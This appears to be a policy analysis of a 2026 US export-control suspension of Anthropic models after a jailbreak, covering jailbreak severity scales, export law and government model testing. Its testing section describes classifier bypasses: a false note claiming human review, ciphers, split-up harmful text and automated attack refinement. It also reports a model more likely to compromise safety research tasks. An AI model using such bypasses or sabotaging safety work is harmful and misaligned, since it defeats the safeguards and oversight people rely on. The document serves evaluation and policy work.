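If an assessor gave the capability gain a one instead of a zero, the other three axes would count, and the finding could plausibly have reached low or medium. Breadth would be above zero because the technique revealed several flaws. Discoverability would have started low, because Amazon reported the technique privately, and would have risen if the details had spread. Even a jailbreak that works on everything, needs a single prompt and is widely available online is "informational" with a capability gain of zero, but it could be quite serious with a gain of one. Assessors therefore have to be most careful when choosing between zero and one, and Anthropic's evidence from June is incomplete on that point. Zero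 was the wrong score if the same technique could have revealed flaws that only Fable 5 was able to find.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a critical flaw disclosed in December 2021 in widely used logging software. In Anthropic's two more severe examples, a model jailbroken at that time finds the flaw when no other tool can. Even if the technique worked only on this flaw and so scored zero for breadth, assessors could raise the level because the flaw was so dangerous. In the third example, a present-day model finds the same flaw after a jailbreak. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the finding is rated CJS-0.

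The model does the same thing in all three examples, and only the alternatives have changed. The third example doesn't break the rule against lowering a score, because it is a new calculation made later, and the rule prevents people from overriding an existing one.

### When every rival can do the same

A scale built this way will give the same behaviour lower scores as other models improve. In one sense this is right, because an attacker who can get help from Kimi K2.7 gains nothing by jailbreaking Fable 5, while blocking Fable 5 still inconveniences people trying to repair their software. Anthropic argues that if many widely available models can find a flaw, it is better for Fable 5 to find it too, so that somebody fixes it. It cites the security community's long-held view that finding and responsibly disclosing flaws helps defenders more than attackers.

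Anthropic has since relaxed its own restrictions. Fable 5.1, released in September, uses a model that matches or beats Mythos 5 in the company's cyber tests. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Fable 5.1 lets every user look for vulnerabilities in source code. Less than three months after the order, ordinary subscribers could ask a stronger model for most of what Amazon's researchers had needed a jailbreak to get, though the classifiers apparently still block exploits. Anthropic made the change itself, so it doesn't prove that the behaviour was safe in June, but it does suggest the company meant what it said about the low risk.

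This reasoning causes problems if every developer uses it. Suppose five companies have equally capable models with the same weakness in their safeguards. Each company can score its own jailbreak at zero because the other four models provide the same help, so no finding rises above "informational" even though attackers can use any of the five. Only the first company whose jailbreak exposes a new ability gets a high score. A developer that releases a powerful model with poor safeguards therefore lowers the severity scores of other companies' later jailbreaks.

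A clearer definition of "available" would help with part of this. FAR.AI's testers needed less than $300 to break each of two leading models. If an ability counts as available whenever someone can get it by jailbreaking a competitor's model, the weakest safeguards in the industry will set the standard for everyone. Anthropic's guide does not clearly rule this out. The scale could count an ability as available only if other models provide it without a bypass. Anthropic applied that stricter test in its own comparison in June, when it said the other models could find Amazon's flaws without any bypass.

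Assessors could also report two scores, one for the harm a jailbreak makes possible and one for how much it adds to what attackers already have. Log4Shell would still score high on the first but zero on the second. Readers could at least tell a harmless ability from a dangerous one that has become common.

### Who does the scoring

Anthropic wrote the first draft of a scale that officials might use to judge the company, and under that draft its own worst episode receives the lowest possible rating. That is a good reason to be suspicious of the draft, but not enough to reject it. Capability gain and breadth are sensible things to measure, and any honest scale would probably include them. Anthropic also published the draft and asked for criticism.

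How the scale is applied is a bigger worry than who wrote it. A developer that wants a score of zero has a reason to keep testing weaker models until one reproduces the result. In June, Anthropic chose the models, ran the tests and decided what counted as the same demonstration. The rule against lowering a score does not prevent this problem, because the developer's choices affect the score when it is first calculated. The draft also does not say who decides that a score should be higher.

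People who report jailbreaks already complain about this kind of arrangement. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests unreleased models for many developers. Drawing on its experience in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, he and his co-authors write that the companies listen but dispute how severe a finding is, set their own timetables for repairs and don't guarantee that they will act at all. OpenAI and Anthropic pay outsiders for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but the outsiders must sign a confidentiality agreement and cannot see the criteria the companies use to grade their work.

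A public scale solves the last of these problems for cyber jailbreaks, because researchers can now calculate a score and dispute it. Anthropic has also opened a programme for outsiders to submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. In disputed cases, though, someone other than the developer should run the comparison, such as CAISI or a private tester that the developer doesn't pay.

Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reported on 10 November that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed rating jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which are much like three of Anthropic's axes. The Forum is an industry-supported non-profit whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. A scale that competitors agree on is less likely to favour one of them, but they would still be writing the standard for their own products,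 and they share an interest in scores that don't lead to suspensions.

It is still a proposal, and no government body appears to have adopted either version. Anthropic has started to use the vocabulary. In its system card for Fable 5.1, the company reports no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak", which does not rule out one rated high.

The Forum's proposal resembles the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the security industry uses to rate software flaws. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* looks for lessons in CVSS and two systems used alongside it. CVSS rates how severe a flaw is, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimates how likely attackers are to use it, and Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization helps an organisation decide how to respond. Anthropic's draft combines severity and likelihood in one number, since discoverability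 is about likelihood, and mostly leaves out how to respond.

Officials most need the third. Anthropic has promised to start deploying countermeasures immediately for the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple a power grid or a banking system. The draft has no equivalent for governments, such as a severity level below which they should leave a model online. If Amazon's finding was a CJS-0, almost any such threshold would have ruled out suspending Fable 5 because of the jailbreak alone. A threshold would not have addressed officials' other reported worry, Chinese access to Mythos, which did not depend on a jailbreak.

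## Whether export-control law reaches access to a model

Lutnick's letter of 12 June did not mention the jailbreak, cybersecurity or Amazon's warning, as Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models* points out. He relied on the risk that foreign military intelligence would get hold of the models, and on a power over new technologies that his department had apparently never used. The order's legality therefore depends more on what counts as exporting an AI model than on how bad the jailbreak was.

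### The letter and its two grounds

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. In its main sentence, which the News Times reprinted, Lutnick required a licence for any export, re-export or in-country transfer of the two models, including deemed exports. A re-export is a shipment from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer is a change of user or use within a foreign country. Lutnick cited two provisions.

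Section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters, in a story carried by Dawn, that the department had not used this power before.

Section 744.22(b) of the EAR, the military-intelligence rule, is narrower. It lets BIS tell a company that specific exports need a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach a "military-intelligence end user" in a country of concern, such as China, Russia or Venezuela. Mayer Brown notes that the rule applies to any item subject to the regulations, so BIS can use it for items that never needed a licence before.

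Lutnick did not use classification 4E091, the control-list entry for model weights (a model's trained parameters), though some commentary names it as the legal basis. The Biden administration created the entry in January 2025 through the AI Diffusion Rule. Mayer Brown and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* both list only the emerging-technology power and the military-intelligence rule as the letter's legal grounds.

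Lawyers disagree about whether the Diffusion Rule still exists. Rozenshtein writes that Trump rescinded it immediately on returning to office, and the Harvard essay dates the rescission to May 2025. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* reports only that Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. Mayer Brown describes a policy of not enforcing it, and so did Chris McGuire when he discussed the June order with ChinaTalk. The rule is probably still on the books but unenforced. Commerce had said the rule "would have stifled American innovation", so reviving it for one American company would have been embarrassing.

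### Whether the letter covered the service at all

The main sentence of Lutnick's letter refers to exporting "the Mythos or Fable models" and does not mention remote access, chatbots or APIs (the connections through which one program uses another). Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser now at the Carnegie Endowment, called the letter "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all". If it did not restrict that access, Anthropic only had to avoid sending the models themselves to foreigners and could have left Fable 5 running for its customers.

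Officials clearly meant more than that, since they had demanded by phone that both models be taken down. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted the foreign employees of Mythos 5's trusted partners from the licence requirement. They would not have needed an exemption if remote use of the model had never required a licence. Mayer Brown therefore reads the letter as treating remote access as a "release" of the model. Phillips-Robins may have the better reading of the wording, but a company under threat of criminal penalties would have been reckless to rely on it.

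### Is a model "technology"?

The export regulations (EAR) cover commodities, software and technology. ECRA defines technology as information "necessary" to develop, produce or use such an item, while the EAR use the word "required". The design of a jet engine is technology because building the engine requires it. Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick did not say what Fable 5 was needed for. The regulatory definition includes the word "models", but it has since at least 1996, so the word is little help in deciding whether the definition covers chatbots.

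Rozenshtein distinguishes three things Commerce might have meant to control: the weights, the answers a model gives, and access to the running model. The weights fit export-control law best because they are a file that someone can copy and take away. The Harvard essay also says that letting someone work directly with the weights is probably a release of technology.

The government's most interesting argument concerns the model's answers. If Fable 5 wrote a working exploit for a user in Moscow, that text might be information necessary to use hacking software that the regulations already cover. The text would also have gone from the United States to Moscow, which would avoid much of the difficulty about remote use.

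This argument supports controlling certain answers, but Lutnick restricted the models themselves. He did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone build or use. Most of what Fable 5 produces, such as a recipe or a contract summary, is unrelated to the control list. Rozenshtein thinks a ban on all access would have to be justified as a precaution, on the ground that Anthropic's filters could not reliably separate the dangerous answers from the rest. The parties disagreed about whether the filters could do that.

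The government could also treat the model as software, which would avoid the definition of technology. That would work for a copy sent abroad, since the military-intelligence rule covers software too. It would work less well for foreigners inside the United States, because a deemed export requires the release of technology or source code, and the regulations exclude object code, the version of a program that a computer runs and people can't easily read. Weights arguably resemble object code more than source code, so if the government called them software, it might lose its control over foreign engineers who handle them in the United States.

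Overall, Commerce has a good case that weights are a controllable item. But Anthropic's customers never receive the weights.

### Is remote use an export?

A Fable 5 user sends a prompt over the internet and gets an answer, while the model stays on a server. Export law has long covered intangible things, including software and technical data sent electronically. According to Tech Policy Press, the novelty is in applying rules for separate transfers of an identifiable item to a continuously available service. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) similarly describes the order as extending laws about transfers to "the mere usage" of a model.

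In advisory opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS concluded that remote use of cloud software is not an export if it transfers no technology or source code. An advisory opinion is the bureau's written answer to a question about how its rules apply. According to Mayer Brown, companies across the industry have relied on these three opinions, and BIS still had them on its website at the end of June 2026.

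A 2016 BIS rule supports the same conclusion. BIS explained that a release has to reveal something about the underlying technology, so a brief look at an item or "potential access" to it is not necessarily enough. Fable 5's users do not see its weights, source code or architecture.

In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would amend ECRA so that BIS could regulate remote access to controlled items. According to an American Action Forum analysis, the bill is meant to limit foreigners' ability to use such items through the internet or cloud computing. It was still pending when the controls ended. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both take the bill as a sign that legislators thought BIS did not yet have this power.

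The government has reasonable answers to some of these objections. Legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power that an agency already has, and one chamber's vote does not change the law. Advisory opinions are not statutes either, and an agency can change its position. The old opinions dealt with ordinary software, whereas someone using a jailbroken Fable 5 might gain skills that the export rules exist to protect. But an agency that changes its position would normally explain why, and Lutnick threatened prosecution for something that was still legal under the opinions on his own department's website.

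Commerce's best technical argument is probably distillation. A foreign developer can ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, so access gradually transfers some of the model's abilities. Anthropic has itself accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of doing this. The Harvard essay compares this to object code, which a determined engineer can turn back into something like source code. The regulations still don't treat giving a foreigner object code as a deemed export, so the possibility of laborious copying has not been enough in the past to make access a deemed export. Distillation would also better justify restricting bulk querying than cutting off someone who asks Fable 5 ten questions a day.

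In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export attorney Loveless defends the government's case more broadly. Loveless argues that export law exists to govern this kind of dual-use capability, and that officials who fear a leak should stop the export first and settle the technical merits later. This is a good argument for acting before the facts about the jailbreak were certain, but Loveless assumes that remote use was an export, and an emergency does not change the definition of an export.

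At least one of Anthropic's possible defences also looks weak. The Harvard essay suggests that the company might rely on section 734.7 of the EAR, which exempts software that is already widely available, but Anthropic sold access to Fable 5 and never gave out copies. If a customer's chat does not release the model, millions of such chats probably did not publish it.

The government restricts some online services under a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). The Treasury's sanctions on Russia under that law explicitly cover some "cloud-based services". Commerce could cite this as a sensible way to treat services, but IEEPA covers many more kinds of transaction than ECRA does. IEEPA also bars controls on "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. The Harvard essay found no other law that would clearly support the June order.

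The government's case is weakest on remote use, because the advisory opinions, the 2016 rule and the pending bill all suggest that BIS could control only transfers of the item itself.

### Can a rule about named countries apply worldwide?

The military-intelligence rule applies to users in particular countries, but Lutnick required a licence for the whole world. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that even the UK AI Security Institute lost access while it was evaluating the models. According to Gizmodo, Trump refused British Prime Minister Keir Starmer's request for an exemption.

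The government would answer that a Chinese intelligence officer could open an account through a front company in Toronto or Singapore, and that the rule covers "diversion" to a military-intelligence user as well as direct sales. If Anthropic couldn't tell which foreign customers were fronts, any foreign account might give the Chinese government access to the models. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for seeing a risk.

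That is a fair argument for looking beyond the listed countries, but it is hard to extend to every foreign person. The rule refers to "specific" exports, and a requirement that covers every foreign person is not very specific. A British government laboratory also seems unlikely to have passed the models to Russian intelligence. An intelligence officer with a front company in Toronto could presumably set one up in Ohio, where the order did not formally apply. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds "without precedent".

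The emerging-technology power has no list of countries, so Commerce could use it to justify the worldwide reach. But section 4817 requires the government to first identify a technology as emerging or foundational, through an interagency process with public comment. In the letter that Rep. Liccardo's office released, House members asked Lutnick whether the department had gone through an interagency and public process before it treated the models as emerging technology. Kessler later testified that the order had no interagency review, so the department almost certainly had not.

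Commerce can reply that section 4817 expressly mentions telling a person that a licence is required as an interim control. Congress therefore expected the department to use letters like this one. That answers an objection to the form of the control, but does not excuse skipping the identification.

Lutnick seems to have relied on the military-intelligence rule to act quickly and on the emerging-technology power to apply the order worldwide. A court would probably want at least one of these authorities to support the entire order.

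### Three people under the old reading and the new one

The table shows how the change affects individual cases. In these examples, the engineer has a temporary work visa, not a green card, and the American is travelling in Paris.

| Person | Under BIS's earlier reading | Under the letter as Commerce applied it |
|---|---|---|
| A Canadian in Toronto who uses Fable 5 | Not an export | Anthropic needs a licence |
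| A Canadian engineer at Anthropic in San Francisco | Using the model is not an export. Working with the weights is probably a deemed export to Canada, but needed no licence in practice | Anthropic needs a licence for both |
| An American in Paris who uses Fable 5 | Not an export | Anthropic needs a licence, because the model is going to a foreign destination |

Lutnick's wording covered exports to any destination worldwide or to any foreign person. Anthropic described the order more narrowly, as a ban on access by foreign nationals, which would leave Americans free to use Fable 5 anywhere. But if remote use is an export, an answer sent to an American in Paris is an export to France. Anthropic would then have needed to know each user's location as well as their nationality.

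The letter of 26 June, which Semafor first reported, let Anthropic's foreign staff, including the engineer, work with Mythos 5 again. It did not mention Fable 5, so the engineer could not return to that model until 30 June. Rozenshtein points out that a control on the weights alone would have affected only people like the engineer, not the Canadian in Toronto. It might also have kept out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem.

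The order could have covered people who didn't know they were using Fable 5. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* gives the example of a sales platform or coding tool that passes requests to the model in the background. If a foreign employee of an Ohio company used such a tool, that could count as a deemed export. The firm advised Anthropic's customers to trace every such connection.

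### What makes an is-informed letter different

An is-informed letter binds only the company that receives it, unlike a published rule. OpenAI could therefore keep selling GPT-5.5 to foreigners on 12 June, even though Anthropic said that model could find the same flaws.

BIS usually sends these letters about narrow transactions. Just Security gives the example of letters that require American firms to get a licence before selling chips or chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China who may be involved in weapons of mass destruction. BIS often follows up with a broader public rule. Its letter to Anthropic named no suspect buyer and covered every customer abroad.

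A licence decision comes later, when the company applies to make a particular export and other departments review the application. Kessler relied on this difference in July to defend the lack of interagency sign-off. According to S&P Global, he said BIS doesn't "necessarily" use the same interagency process for letters as for licences.

This makes sense for a shipment of chips, because the letter only pauses the sale and the other departments review the company's licence application. It made much less sense for Fable 5, which had been released to hundreds of millions of people, because Anthropic could hardly apply for a licence for each foreign customer. In practice the letter was the final decision, and the other departments had no formal part in it.

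Kessler's answer may also have hurt the government's legal case. It fits the military-intelligence rule, under which BIS can act alone, but it is close to an admission that Commerce skipped the steps required to use its emerging-technology power.

### What a court can review

People who challenge a federal agency normally rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a judge strike down a decision that was arbitrary or had too little evidence behind it. Section 4821 of ECRA removes most of this protection by exempting what officials do under ECRA from the Act's rulemaking requirements and judicial review provisions. A challenger therefore can't simply argue that Commerce misjudged the jailbreak, or that weaker models could do the same work.

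Under the same exemption, BIS generally does not have to collect public comments before it issues an export rule. It could therefore have published a rule quickly, which undermines the excuse that a private letter was needed for speed.

Courts can still hear two kinds of claim. One is that the order violated the Constitution, for example by restricting speech or by depriving a company of its business without a fair process. The other is that officials acted entirely outside the powers Congress gave them (*ultra vires*).

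Claims of the second kind rarely succeed. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington rejected FedEx's argument that Commerce went beyond ECRA by penalising carriers who did not know they were helping with an illegal export. A challenger has to show that the agency broke a clear command in the statute, and a plausible argument that it misread the law is not enough. This standard matters for the June order because most criticisms of the order are that Commerce stretched ambiguous terms such as "release". The failure to identify the models as an emerging technology is a more promising ground for a challenge, because the statute spells out the identification process.

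A company could also ignore the letter, wait for a penalty and then argue before a judge that no export had taken place. Few companies would try this, because their executives would risk prison.

### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Anthropic did not sue over the export controls, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that builds drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, filed its complaint in the federal district court in Washington on 23 June, as The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reports. The case number is 1:26-cv-02225. Legion is American, but some of the software developers it employs are Canadians who work from Canada, so they were in the same position as the Canadian in Toronto.

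Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", arguing that a company that falls behind in AI cannot catch up later. It asked the court to set the directive aside and said it would seek a preliminary injunction to stop enforcement in the meantime. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) summarises Legion's claims that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the government had exceeded its powers under ECRA and IEEPA.

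Legion also argued that Fable 5 and its answers are "informational materials". The protection for such materials limits IEEPA, but Lutnick cited ECRA, which has no equivalent. The argument would become useful if the government fell back on IEEPA to defend the order. Legion's most important claim is that Commerce exceeded ECRA, and that claim has to meet the demanding standard from the FedEx case.

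Anthropic stayed out of the lawsuit. When reporters asked about it, the company pointed to an earlier statement that it was "grateful to the administration" for working to resolve the matter. Negotiation brought the models back within 18 days, and HSF Kramer advises other companies to consider negotiating before going to court. Anthropic had the most direct claim but never challenged the order in court, so the legal question was left to a customer that had not received the letter.

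News reports and law-firm notes describe the complaint but don't mention a government response or a ruling. Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion filed, which gave the government an obvious argument that the case is moot, since there is no longer an order for the court to set aside.

Legion could reply that the case should continue, because American courts do not usually let a defendant end a case by stopping the disputed conduct if it remains free to resume it. In 2024 the Supreme Court applied this principle to the FBI, which had taken a man off the No Fly List and then argued that his lawsuit was over. Lutnick expressly reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement, and 18 days is far too short for a court to reach a final judgment. The government could respond that a new order would depend on new facts, and that nobody can say whether it would affect Legion. A judge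 could reasonably rule for either side.

Lifting the controls did not settle what Commerce is allowed to do. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that Lutnick's letter of 30 June sets no criteria for reimposing the requirement and does not provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal. The letter also gives no protection to customers, who had no say when the controls began or ended. In August, the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026) published a letter in which senators still referred to the department's "infrequently used authority" and a settlement reached "outside of public view".

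Anthropic seems to have prepared for another order. HSF Kramer reports that the company changed its privacy policy to say it may collect data on users' citizenship and nationality. If it can sort users by nationality, it could obey a similar order without cutting off Americans at home. That would reduce the damage from a second order, but it might also make officials less reluctant to issue one.

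### A more regular route

Phillips-Robins objects that the export laws "are not a roving license to ban unsafe products", and thinks the administration should ask Congress for a new law if it fears dangerous models. BIS has a more orderly way to act under existing law. Mayer Brown suggests the 0Y521 series, a holding category on the control list for items that seem to need a control but don't yet have their own entry. BIS places an item there with the agreement of the Defense and State departments and publishes the decision. The listing lapses after a year unless BIS extends it or moves the item to a permanent entry.

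BIS has already used the category for a kind of AI: in January 2020 it listed software that trains neural networks to recognise objects in satellite images. Exporters needed a licence for every destination except Canada.

For frontier models, BIS could describe the abilities that worry it and publish a technical threshold. Every developer would then know whether the control covered its model, and OpenAI would face the same rule as Anthropic. The other departments would take part before the control began, which would remove one of the main objections to the June letter. But a good threshold might take time to write, and BIS might not want to tell attackers which abilities it fears. In an emergency, it could still send a letter and later replace it with a published listing, much as it has done with chips.

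A 0Y521 listing would let BIS require a licence before Anthropic copied Fable 5's weights to a data centre in Frankfurt, but it would not settle whether remote use needs one. Under the bureau's advisory opinions, Anthropic would not need a licence to let someone in Frankfurt use the model on a server in Virginia, unless Congress passed the Remote Access Security Act or the courts accepted Commerce's new reading.

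## Whether government evaluators can validate a model in the time available

Whichever law officials rely on, they need someone to tell them what a model can do. Kessler told Congress in July that this work belonged to CAISI. The executive order allows at most 30 days of government access before a covered model goes to trusted partners. CAISI and its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), are good at finding weaknesses, but showing within a month that no serious weakness remains is much harder.

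### What a test has to establish

Testers need to know what the model can do without its safeguards, how hard those safeguards are to defeat, and whether the version they tested is the one people will use.

To measure capability, government evaluators need a version of the model that doesn't refuse and has no classifiers in front of it. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* shows that testing through an ordinary account can give badly misleading results. Outsiders who tested Fable 5 through its API got a refusal whenever a classifier flagged their prompt. In Anthropic's coding tool, Opus 4.8 answered the flagged prompts instead, and the tool recorded the switch in a separate log rather than in the answer. A tester who didn't search the logs would have scored Opus 4.8's answers as Fable 5's.

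To test the safeguards, evaluators need the protections switched on, and they learn much faster if they can see the classifier's scores. Suppose a classifier blocks every prompt that scores above 0.5, and two prompts score 0.95 and 0.60. An outsider sees only two refusals, while a tester with access to the scores knows that the second prompt is close to getting through and can work on that one.

Testers can check a model's version partly through record-keeping. A developer can supply a digital fingerprint of the weights, which changes if anyone alters the file. But the product also includes classifiers, hidden instructions and rules for sending requests to other models, and the company can change all of these without altering the weights. Two days after Fable 5's launch, Anthropic noted in the model's system card that an earlier edition had described only the "initial version" of its safeguards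 on AI development work. Testers therefore need a list of every component and continued access after the launch.

### What the two institutes have found

The American and British institutes have tested Anthropic's models together since 2024, when they published the NIST report *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. Over the following year they repeatedly attacked the classifiers that protected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, before and after release. Anthropic reports that the testers got past the classifiers entirely by adding a note that falsely claimed a human had already reviewed the request. They also hid requests in ciphers and broke harmful text into innocent-looking pieces. Later they built a system that improves attacks automatically and used it to turn a weak jailbreak into a universal one.

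Anthropic fixed or worked on each of these problems, so the testing made the product safer. The testing required a long collaboration, with daily contact during the critical phases.

Fable 5 got less testing time. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* summarises the outside tests that Anthropic described in its system card. In the table, a single-turn request is one question with one answer.

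| Tester | What they tested | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Fable 5's safeguards | About 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak, two narrow ones on simpler tasks |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5's safeguards | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | Opus 4.8 with Fable 5's safeguards | 20 hours | Failed to create ransomware |
| Unnamed partner | Final version of Fable 5 | 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques | No help with single-turn attack requests |
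| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with an earlier version of the safeguards | Five days | Exploited a flaw in Firefox |
| AISI | Final version of Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | A single-turn jailbreak, then multi-step malicious actions, but no complete long attack |

AISI's result is the most important one. Its jailbreak worked on requests to find and exploit software flaws, which is roughly what Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do a few days later. The two techniques may have been different, but a public document described this type of weakness on the day of the launch. The testers had done their job, but nobody had decided in advance how such a finding should affect the release.

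AISI described its findings as "interim results from a compressed testing window" and said it had to adapt its methods substantially for long tasks. It also warned against using the hours it spent, some of which went on building the test, to compare Fable 5's robustness with that of other models.

The institute looks for more than misuse. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* highlights the institute's finding that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. A jailbreak test would not reveal this behavior, because the model engages in it without a malicious user.

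CAISI's work on Fable 5 is much harder to assess, because the public knows the centre's verdict only through Anthropic. In a letter praising the centre, Senator Budd's office (2026) cites two published evaluations, both of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

### What a clean result is worth

If testers make 300 attempts to get past a safeguard and every one fails, the safeguard's true failure rate could still be above zero, because the result may be luck. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of succeeding and the attempts are independent, the chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

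If 1% of attempts succeed, the chance that 300 in a row are blocked is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. Testers who see 300 blocked attempts in a row can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. To lower that limit to 0.1%, they need 3,000 attempts without a failure. The limit is roughly three divided by the number of attempts, so making it ten times lower takes ten times as much testing.

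A computer can send 3,000 single questions overnight, but long tasks in which a model works on its own are far slower. In an AISI experiment in July, no model had more than 43 runs. Even 43 runs without a failure would have ruled out only failure rates above about 7%. Similarly, if the 30 jailbreak techniques in the table were a random sample of public techniques and none of them worked, nearly 10% of public techniques could still work.

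These calculations assume that the test prompts resemble what attackers will send, but attackers have good reason to send something else. A classifier might block 3,000 plainly worded test requests and miss every request written in a particular cipher. Its measured failure rate would be zero, but an attacker who discovered the cipher would succeed every time. Likewise, no number of ordinary requests would have revealed the false note about human review, because somebody had to think of trying it.

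The shortcut probably gives too low a limit for the public bug bounty. With no universal jailbreak in 100,000 attempts, it would put the rate below 0.003%, but many participants probably tried the same well-known tricks, so the attempts provided far less evidence than 100,000 independent ones would have. The bounty produced two narrow jailbreaks, while AISI's specialists needed only a few hours to find one.

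A better measure against an attacker who adapts is how much skilled work it takes to break the safeguards. Evaluators can't put a simple confidence limit on that, though, because the next team may be cleverer or luckier. Automated trials are still useful for comparing models and for checking that an update hasn't reintroduced an old vulnerability. Anthropic's automated attacker succeeded in 5.4% of its attempts against Fable 5 and 56.6% against Opus 4.8. These results are good evidence that the new safeguards were stronger, but weak evidence about what a determined intelligence service could do, which was the danger Lutnick's letter cited.

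### Testing a moving product

Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The four releases were about 16 days apart on average. If the government had reviewed each model for the full 30 days, it would usually have had two Google models in review at once, as well as those from Anthropic and OpenAI. Some of the four may not have qualified for review, but nobody outside the process can tell which.

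Testers can reuse some work between versions by saving every successful attack and running them all again whenever the developer changes something. But a new version may have new abilities as well as different safeguards. Franco's study confirmed jailbreaks about three times as often on September's Fable 5.1 as on June's Fable 5, so a good result for the earlier model would have been a poor guide to the later one.

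Safeguards also change between releases. Anthropic replaced a Fable 5 classifier within three weeks of the launch, at the government's urging. In a May 2025 report on its protections, Anthropic wrote that their effectiveness "may shift dynamically" and that it would keep checking whether its conclusions still held. Officials who approved a model based on one month's tests would likewise need to keep testing after release to know whether the approval was still justified.

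### CAISI's money, staff and leadership

CAISI is a very small part of NIST in the spring budget documents. In its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, NIST requests $16 million on top of the centre's $11 million base, for a total of $27 million. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts the planned total at $28 million. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the centre actually received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years. Its funding was still $10 million a year in November, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. That is about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets.

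The budget submission has no separate headcount for CAISI. It lists 93 positions in 2026 for all of NIST's AI work, including CAISI. The extra money would pay for 34 more positions, though NIST expected these to equal 25 full-time staff in the first year. Two of the new posts are for senior specialists in offensive hacking, with salaries of about $144,000 and $169,000. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the House science committee in July that it was hard to recruit evaluators who could easily earn more in the private sector.

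Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has a bill that would give the centre a permanent legal basis and $20 million a year. He thinks it will eventually need about $100 million. He offered an amendment for that amount but withdrew it because nobody could yet say what the centre would require.

Leadership has been just as unsettled. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 20 July that his successor, Chris Fall, had resigned after three months. Six days before that report, Kessler had pointed to CAISI as the department's source of assessments. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has overseen the centre since Fall's resignation. By November it had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but still no permanent head.

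NIST planned to publish eight rapid evaluation reports on frontier models in 2027 with the extra money, and four without it. CAISI doesn't publish every evaluation it does, and it had completed over 40 by May, so it can do more than four a year. But Google alone released four models in seven weeks. With its present budget, CAISI probably has to choose between testing many models lightly and testing a few well.

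The methods are unfinished too. On 24 November the centre asked for public comment on NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is the extra ability a person gets from using a model, similar to "capability gain" on Anthropic's severity scale. Commerce had imposed export controls on two models over a similar question five months earlier.

### How independent the testing is

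Kessler told the House committee that the government "makes its own independent assessments" of frontier models, S&P Global reported. The government can choose its own tests and reach its own conclusions, but it depends on the companies for nearly everything else.

Developers decide whether to provide a version of the model without safeguards, how much documentation to include and how long testers can keep it. The staff and computing that Anthropic promised in June are useful because its engineers know where the model behaves oddly and long tests are expensive to run. But a company that supplies the model, the experts and the computers can influence what testers examine without asking for a favourable result. CAISI would be in a stronger position if it could pay for its own computing and repeat the most important tests without company staff present.

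Evaluators can also lose access to a company's models. AISI had produced the most revealing published test of Fable 5. One release later, Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1 before its release on 1 September, although American organisations had it, according to a *Financial Times* story summarised in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026). The British government replied that AISI still worked closely with the company. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that neither side had disclosed whether AISI would get the model later.

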